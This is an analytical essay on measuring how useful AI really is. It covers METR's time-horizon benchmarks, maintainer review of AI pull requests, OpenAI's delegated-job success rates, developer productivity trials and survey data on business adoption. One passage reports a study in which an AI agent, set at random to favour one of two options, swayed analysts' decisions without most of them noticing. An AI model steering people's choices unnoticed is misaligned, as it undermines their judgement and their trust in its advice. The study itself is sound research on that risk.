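Automatic scoring makes these omissions hard to avoid, because benchmark builders keep problems that come with tests and drop ones like "make the manual easier to follow", which no simple test can judge. Suppose a team has 100 jobs, and a benchmark includes only the 40 that have tests. If a model succeeds at 80% of those 40 and 30% of the rest, it scores 80% on the benchmark but can do only 50 of the 100 jobs. The score is accurate for the tested jobs but has poor construct validity as a measure of how well the model would do the team's work as a whole.

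METR's time-horizon tasks are tidier than real work in other ways too. In *Against the METR graph*, the research writer Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences. The tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, rarely limit resources or punish a single mistake, and take place in settings that change little unless the agent acts. These conditions don't hold for someone repairing a shop's payment system on a busy Saturday.

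### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In its August 2025 study, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 problems from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to fix each one. The agent's changes passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. That was in line with METR's time-horizon results for tasks of this length, so the problems were not unusually hard. But METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged that none was ready to use as it stood.

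Four of those 15 changes had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly do what the problem required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original fixes had taken. A change that fails review can therefore still save time if the reviewer finds the faults quickly.

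Four rejections are too few to show that passing the tests is unrelated to whether a change is acceptable. If reviewers accepted half of all such changes, they would still reject four in a row one time in sixteen. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter rules than much other software.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project. Merging a PR means accepting it. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

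The maintainers accepted 68% of those human fixes. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores.

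The maintainers rejected some changes only for poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem. It made little difference when METR also counted changes that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The models still scored only about half as well as on the tests.

METR did not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a reviewer comments, and METR thought better instructions could probably fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was from 2025, and code quality was already improving. METR also saw signs that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference in growth was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. The evidence that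 a gap existed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was growing.

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge the work. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with the maintainer's written criteria. The criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions. This brings many of the unwritten rules into the score, but creating 100 tasks at 40 hours each would take one person about two years of full-time work.

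When Cognition launched FrontierCode in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, was headlined "86.6% of AI PRs Fail the Merge Bar". This headline overstates the result, because the hardest tasks in a difficult benchmark are not a fair sample of the changes people ask AI to make.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The earlier score of 13.4% came from a different version of the benchmark, so the increase doesn't measure progress. But 13.4% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, and merging AI-written code unread because of the 49.1% score is a large risk.

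### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has studied jobs that its researchers actually gave to agents. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often the agents finished without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
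| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, and 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves their answers.

These jobs had no answer key, so OpenAI had to estimate how long a person would have needed and whether the agent had succeeded. Such estimates depend on a classifier, a rule or program that sorts cases into categories. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use. Whether this job counts as a success might depend on whether the classifier is strict enough to treat the engineer's answer as help.

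Unclear outcomes also make success rates uncertain. OpenAI left them out of its success charts in September, according to The Rundown AI. If 40 of 100 jobs succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

The results also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. At OpenAI's rates for the two types of work, a researcher who delegates one monitoring job for every three serving jobs would see 38.5% of them succeed. With three monitoring jobs for every serving job, 65.5% would succeed, though the agents would be no better. The success rate might also stay flat while the agents improve, if researchers come to trust them and give them harder jobs.

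OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed how they delegated work between March and October, so the doubling from 23% to 46% may overstate or understate the gain in capability. Recalculating October's rate with March's mix of jobs would remove some of this uncertainty. Both rates also exclude work that researchers kept for themselves, so the 46% is a share of delegated jobs rather than of all research.

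Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet when a survey put a hypothetical trade to 101 people, the typical respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the agents. The complaints are compatible with that answer if the agents' failures are easy to notice.

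### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data and figures from Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. METR hasn't measured every recent model, so some forecasters extend its results with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. They estimate a newer model's horizon from its ECI score, using the relationship between ECI scores and METR's horizons.

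At an 80% success rate, Naam found that these estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for matching models. For the best models available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The figure for OpenAI is plausible. We can treat the two groups of jobs in the table above as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a scale of doublings, and draw METR's kind of curve through their success rates. This gives rough horizons for OpenAI's delegated work:

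| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | about 2 hours 10 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but they help explain the dispute. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The claim that the gap is widening fast therefore depends heavily on which success rate one chooses.

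Naam lists three objections: ECI may be a poor index for this purpose, some of the jobs may be impossible, and Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

The objection to ECI gives good reason to doubt the exact ratio of 33, but there is still a gap without ECI. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a little over an hour, is about five times the 12 minutes implied for OpenAI months later. Naam also compares the internal data with AI 2027, a scenario for rapid AI progress, and finds larger ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

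Impossible jobs could explain much of the gap. A researcher may ask for an experiment that needs data the company doesn't have, or for a speed-up the hardware can't support. If 15% of jobs are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with the slope of 0.6 used earlier for METR's results, that makes the 80% horizon about a fifth as long. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any job length. A steady share of impossible jobs would also help explain why the 80% horizon barely moved while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

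METR's tasks differ because people had completed most of them. The fair comparison for the agent's success rate at OpenAI would be how often the researchers there finish the same jobs without help. But a manager may still reasonably count some impossible jobs against the agent, since a good employee would notice the problem early and say so instead of spending hours trying.

The objection about Anthropic can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's results with estimates for matching models. It may explain part of the ratio of 133, which uses the best models from any company. Naam replies in effect that outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

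Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The measure gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings. Comparing this 26% with OpenAI's 46% doesn't show which company is ahead, because Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work and OpenAI's is a success rate on delegated jobs.

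The human times used by METR and OpenAI may also differ, since newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in METR's experiment on its own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, OpenAI could count a job that METR would call an hour long as only 3 to 12 minutes. That difference alone could reduce the ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. The experiment covered only a handful of problems, so it is a reason to be cautious about the ratio but can't provide a corrected one.

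### What was the time horizon meant to measure?

Much of this dispute is factual. OpenAI could have people check a sample of jobs to find out how many were impossible, how long its researchers would have taken and how often the classifier was wrong. Google and Anthropic could do the same, and the answers would raise or lower Naam's ratios.

The rest of the dispute is about what the horizon was meant to measure. METR defined it using its own tasks and explained how they differ from real work, so poor results at OpenAI don't make the measurement wrong. But METR also promoted it in broader terms, describing it in the summary as a measure of "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and predicting that, within a decade, agents would do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. Anyone who uses the chart to forecast when AI will automate research is making a claim about real work,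 and Naam's evidence counts against the most literal forecasts of that kind.

Witkin goes further, concluding that it is "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from the METR graph. One reason Witkin gives is that the models may have seen the answers in training. Of the 35 groups of tasks that Witkin could check in METR's main set, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. Witkin also notes that no model in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result.

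Witkin is more concerned about the human times. METR had only about three successful timings per task, mostly from people it found through its employees' contacts. It paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, though it added bonuses for success and speed. When METR watched 50 of the recordings, it found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

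Witkin argues that the error in the human times may be larger for long tasks, where an expert's knowledge saves the most time. Progress would then be slower than METR's graph suggests, whereas a uniform error would leave the trend unchanged. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's results but lacked the data to test a related possibility, that METR's more skilled people had done the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did find an error in the other direction. METR ignored people's failed attempts when it calculated the times, and accounting for them made the models' horizons 28% to 47% longer.

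Other critics object mainly to forecasting from the graph. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who say it is "misguided" to use the graph to predict the abilities of future AI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus adds that many recent gains probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, not from larger models. That distinction matters for predicting where gains will come from, but a customer who gets a working program has little reason to care which part of the system produced it.

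One reader replied to Witkin that the graph clearly contains some information, and that critics should predict exactly where it will fail so that researchers can check. That is a better conclusion than Witkin's, because the objections are good reasons not to take a "12-hour" horizon literally but don't show that the improvement is an illusion. Success also rose sharply between March and October on OpenAI's own jobs, which didn't come from METR's tasks or use its timings.

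Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks in METR's November update but said much more work was needed. He also said the models' weakness on such tasks was not surprising.

### When benchmarks understate ability

Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is, because some tasks are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter picked out suspicious tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

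Some tests rejected correct programs because they checked for details that the instructions never mentioned. Others were so weak that incomplete work could pass. Only about 70% of the tasks were sound, but the best score had reached 80.3%, so the model must have passed some of the broken ones. The score therefore may not be a fair upper limit, as a sceptic might assume, but an enthusiast can't count every failure on a broken task as a success either.

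Benchmarks differ in how often their tests reject valid work. In its 2026 study, METR also had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The tests had rejected valid work on only one of those problems.

Weak elicitation can lower a score even when every task is sound. Elicitation is the effort testers put into instructions, tools and settings to get a system's best performance. For example, Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed because of the choice of harness. METR spent only a few hours improving the instructions for its 2025 coding agent and gave the agent basic tools. METR suggested that a few good examples from each project might have narrowed the gap between how often the agent's code passed the tests and how often it satisfied a reviewer. A company that uses an agent every day has more reason to make that effort than a tester with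 hundreds of tasks to run.

Benchmarks that allow a single unaided attempt also don't measure what people and agents can do together. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI merged into the public code for Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, the work one contributor merged would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. These times are AI estimates, and some contributors may have merged several days' work at once. But all of this code was good enough for the project to accept, unlike the changes in METR's 2025 study.

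## Can users judge from their own experience how much AI helps?

Benchmark scores can mislead, so people often judge AI by what they have seen it do in their own work. But two people who both use AI may have seen very different things. One might ask a free chatbot for travel advice, while the other pays for an agent that can spend an hour reorganising a large program. One may also have last tried AI a year before the other. Experienced users know which jobs to hand over and how to spot a bad result, but even a skilled user of the best system can be badly wrong about how much time it saves.

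### Karpathy's two groups

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, argued that two groups were misunderstanding each other. The first group had tried a free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and still judged AI by it. They laughed at clips of its mistakes, such as OpenAI's voice mode giving a bad answer when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The second group paid for the best agents, such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They had watched agents finish programming work they would have expected to take days or weeks. Karpathy thought both groups were describing real systems accurately.

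A subscription alone would not move someone from the first group to the second. Karpathy pointed out that search, writing and advice had improved less than technical work, where results are easier to check and business customers pay more. Someone could therefore buy the most expensive plan, use it for emails and see little of what excites programmers.

Many people whose work involves programming still have little experience with coding agents. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that only 40% of the quantitative social scientists surveyed used them regularly in October 2026, up from 20% in March.

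The choice of model can also make a large difference. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot tested a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work where Karpathy's account predicts a large difference.

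In everyday programming, the better model made a much less visible difference. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes that developers merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

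That result is weaker evidence against Karpathy than it looks. The Fable 5 users were already merging about 93% of their changes before the model came out, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, authors merged 95% of the changes themselves, and 90% of the changes had no approval from anyone else. The merge rate can't show whether the better model wrote better code or let people attempt harder jobs. Still, when Fable 5 came back, its former users named it in only 27% of their changes, compared with 82% before the ban. Price may have been one reason for the drop, but they evidently didn't find the older model useless.

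Karpathy's account is therefore a good explanation of why people disagree about what AI can do, but it doesn't show that the second group knows how much AI helps them.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, that tested this. The researchers recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had contributed to their project for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code.

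The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

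Drawing lots for AI use meant that developers couldn't save it for the easy tasks. Because the task list was fixed beforehand, nobody could seem more productive by splitting one job into three or writing longer code. The developers reported their own working times, but they also recorded their screens, so the researchers could check those times.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and results work out as follows:

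| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but even if it were only 2%, the developers' estimate of the time saved would have been far too high.

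They could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI. But they couldn't tell whether AI would speed up their work or slow it down.

The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. One developer knew that a line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, but found this hard to explain to the model.

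AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, but it could help a great deal on unfamiliar ones. One developer, using a feature called Git hooks for the first time, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed about as much as the rest, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They warned against applying the result to other settings, and thought AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The 19% slowdown was also measured with models from early 2025. The developers' misjudgement is likely to remain relevant for longer, because it concerns people's ability to estimate their own speed and doesn't depend on one model.

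### How people can misjudge their own speed

A developer can do a task for the first time only once, so one who used AI never finds out how long the task would have taken without it. Tasks also vary so much that a modest effect is hard to see. Even with 246 tasks, the confidence interval was wide. The average developer did about 15 tasks, a sixteenth of the total, so one person's interval would be about four times as wide on a logarithmic scale, running from roughly 36% less time to 120% more. Most people keep no records, but even someone with perfect records of 15 tasks could not have told a 20% gain from a 20% loss.

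A big success is also easier to remember than many small delays. Suppose AI saves an hour on one task and adds 15 minutes to each of nine others. The user has lost an hour and a quarter overall, but may talk only about the hour saved.

AI can make work feel easier without making it faster. Some developers in the trial said that using AI took less effort, although the researchers found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) describes a survey in which 86% of engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, yet about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied despite saving only 30 minutes a week. They may be right to like it, because less tiring work is a real benefit, but their satisfaction is poor evidence that they work faster.

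Other drawbacks affect someone else or appear later. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) reports that code review is becoming the bottleneck as agents write code faster. A developer who uses an agent may not notice a colleague's extra hour of review. Users may also learn less. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when people used it for explanations instead of handing over the work.

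Expectations probably matter as well. The developers in METR's trial forecast a 24% time saving and afterwards reported 20%, so the experience barely changed their estimate. Becker and colleagues suggest that this optimism may have slowed the work, because developers kept using AI on tasks where they would have been better off without it. The trial can't show how much each cause contributed.

The same gap appears in other studies. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that results based on developers' perceptions were more positive than those based on objective measures. Objective data can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of the developers surveyed said that AI had made them more productive. Editor logs seemed to support this, since the amount AI users typed was growing much faster than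 the amount non-users typed, but developers can type more without getting more done.

People can also fail to notice how much an AI system has influenced their work, even if they overestimate the time it saves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts study data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each main decision, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

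### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. It again randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. In February 2026, it published results for more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026).

| | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
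| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates favour AI, but both intervals include no change and a modest slowdown. METR thinks the figures probably understate the benefit because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. One of the original developers, when asked to return, said "I'm torn" because they wanted to help but really liked using AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said these included jobs that took AI two hours but would take the developer 20.

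If developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the time saved. Suppose AI cuts the time by 5% on the 60% of tasks that developers submit and by 50% on the 40% they hold back. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, AI would reduce the total time by 23% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50%), but the trial would find only a 5% reduction.

Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

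This explanation is somewhat circular, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and the first trial had shown that such expectations can be wrong. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's data to check whether those expectations had any predictive value. AI reduced completion time by about 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. That suggests they had some idea of where AI would help. But TFD gave no confidence intervals for these figures and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference.

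TFD estimated that the overall saving might be about 20%, compared with 6% in the available data, if half the relevant work was missing and resembled the most favourable cases in those data. The saving could be higher still, because the estimate doesn't allow for reductions as large as a job that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. The trial therefore supports neither the claim that AI was still slowing developers down nor the claim that it had doubled their speed.

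### Faster work and more valuable work

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR asked them separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

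Reported speedup and the value of the work can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose someone with a 40-hour week spends four hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and works as before for the other 36. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the person can report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth only as much as whatever they would otherwise have done in those four hours, the value of the week's work hasn't changed.

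Output has the same problem. Kwa (2026), writing for METR but giving a personal view that others there dispute, considered Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. In a common economic model, total output is the output from coding multiplied by the output from other work, each raised to the power of its share of time. It therefore rises by a factor of 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI also uses 1.8 times as much code for the same task, the factor falls to about 2.1.

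Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, or written because it is fun. Kwa's own central estimate was a factor of about 2.5, while the median Anthropic employee had reported a fourfold increase in output. An eightfold increase in code could therefore come with a much smaller, though still very large, gain in research.

METR doubts that even the answers about value are accurate. It looked closely at seven people who answered tenfold or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. That knowledge could have made their answers more accurate, but METR says they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

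The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to take part. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains in value, as we would expect if Karpathy's account is right. But people who benefit more have a reason to use AI more, and heavy users may be more inclined to overestimate how much it helps. The survey can't separate these explanations.

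Looking back, the median survey respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way at that time, and its developers believed AI was making them faster when it was actually slowing them down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so many respondents may really have gained, but their confident recollections of a benefit are not enough to establish one.

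### Choosing AI or getting it by lot

People also judge AI by watching colleagues, and the colleagues who use it are often the most productive. That comparison can mislead. In Anthropic's study of social scientists, researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more work than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated that work higher for quality. But these researchers might have been more productive even without the agents.

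To measure what AI itself contributed, Anthropic recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to more publications. Free access also changed people's habits only modestly, with 42% of those who received it using AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The average over everyone offered the tool could therefore hide a larger benefit for those who used it heavily. Even so, a department that gave everyone an agent would be unwise to expect them all to publish like the early adopters.

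### What a user can learn from experience

Personal experience is good evidence that AI can do a task. If an agent reorganises a program and the result passes a careful review, that one case refutes the claim that AI can't do it, even if many other people's attempts have failed. A failure is weaker evidence that AI can't do the task, because a newer model or better instructions might succeed.

Experience can also reveal a very large gain in speed. Suppose AI cuts the time for typical tasks to a third, and a developer records 15 of them, using AI on about half, chosen at random. If times varied as much as in METR's first trial, the interval for the time saved would run from about 38% to 82%, which clearly shows a benefit. Fifteen tasks would be too few to detect a gain of 20%, and without a fair comparison even an estimate of a threefold gain may be wrong.

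Even careful records of one's own work don't show how much AI helps other people. The same model may slow down a maintainer who has known a project for five years but save a newcomer to the same code several hours.

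## What does adoption show about usefulness?

Both sides also appeal to adoption, which reflects the choices of millions of people instead of one user's impressions, but their arguments rest on assumptions that are weaker than they look. Enthusiasts argue that people and firms wouldn't keep paying for tools that don't help. This assumes that buyers can tell whether a tool helps and that they pay for it because it does. Sceptics argue that if AI were as capable as its makers claim, far more work would already have changed, which assumes that work changes soon after a capable tool arrives.

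### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). By early October 2026, the share was 24.6%, according to a table of the Bureau's results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Some of that growth came from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in "any of its business functions". The new wording raised the rate from about 10% to about 17% almost at once. But the rate then rose another seven percentage points in less than eleven months under the same wording, so much of the growth was real.

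Large firms use AI most. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show their adoption falling. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, use rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Use was 23.3% among firms with one to four employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine. It also varies by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives early May rates of 39.7% in information (which includes software and publishing), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail.

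Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed responses to a longer Census questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26, which about 10% of the firms contacted answered. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in no more than three functions, most often sales and marketing. Where workers used generative AI, the most common tasks were writing or editing (85%), looking for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

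Claude's users give it similar work. In June, Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, reported that work conversations outside the company's coding tool most often produced documents and reports, followed by explanations and email drafts (Anthropic, 2026). Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for roughly 30% of Claude's use but only 4% of American jobs.

### One economy, many adoption rates

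Other ways of counting give very different rates:

| Measure in the United States | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI at work every day in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same question, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
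| Firms whose executives report using AI, weighted by employees | November 2025 | 78% |
| Businesses in Ramp's payment records that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |

Most of these figures come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The 32% comes from Bonney and colleagues, and the rate for Ramp, a company that handles business spending, comes from *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

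Sceptics and enthusiasts can cite 12% and 78% respectively, and both figures can be accurate because they count different things. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the largest 0.9% employ more than half of all workers. When researchers weight firms by size, a company with 1,000 employees counts 1,000 times as much as a company with one, even if only ten of its employees use AI. Allen thinks differences in sampling and weighting explain much of the gap between 18% and 78%. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only to 32%, so the wording of the questions and who answers them probably also matter a good deal. Allen suggests that Census respondents may count only substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

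Payment records aren't subject to that pressure but have other gaps. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp figure as more than half of "all businesses", but the figure covers only Ramp's customers. It also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and it can't show whether anyone used what a firm bought.

Changing the name of the technology in a survey might affect the answers. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Census Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explained that this was formerly called AI. The reported adoption rate barely changed, from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses were unsure, compared with 10% to 11% in late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused this increase.

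### What a payment proves

Suppose an AI subscription costs $30 a month and an hour of an employee's time costs the firm $60. The subscription pays for itself if it saves half an hour a month, or about 0.3% of the employee's working time. A firm that renews it probably gets some benefit, but perhaps far too little to change how anyone works. If the firm instead spends $2,000 a month on agents for each programmer, the agents have to save each programmer more than 33 hours a month, about a fifth of their working time, to break even. Enthusiasts would have a stronger argument if they cited spending per worker rather than the number of firms that pay.

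The benefit can also be much larger than the price. Someone who pays $20 a month might be willing to pay $500, and someone who uses a free tool may benefit without appearing in payment records.

The argument from payment also assumes that buyers know whether the tool helps. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and a firm can make the same mistake. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study found that firms had become good at predicting their own use of AI. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and about 21% were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, so firms may not know what AI will do for them even when they can predict that they will use it.

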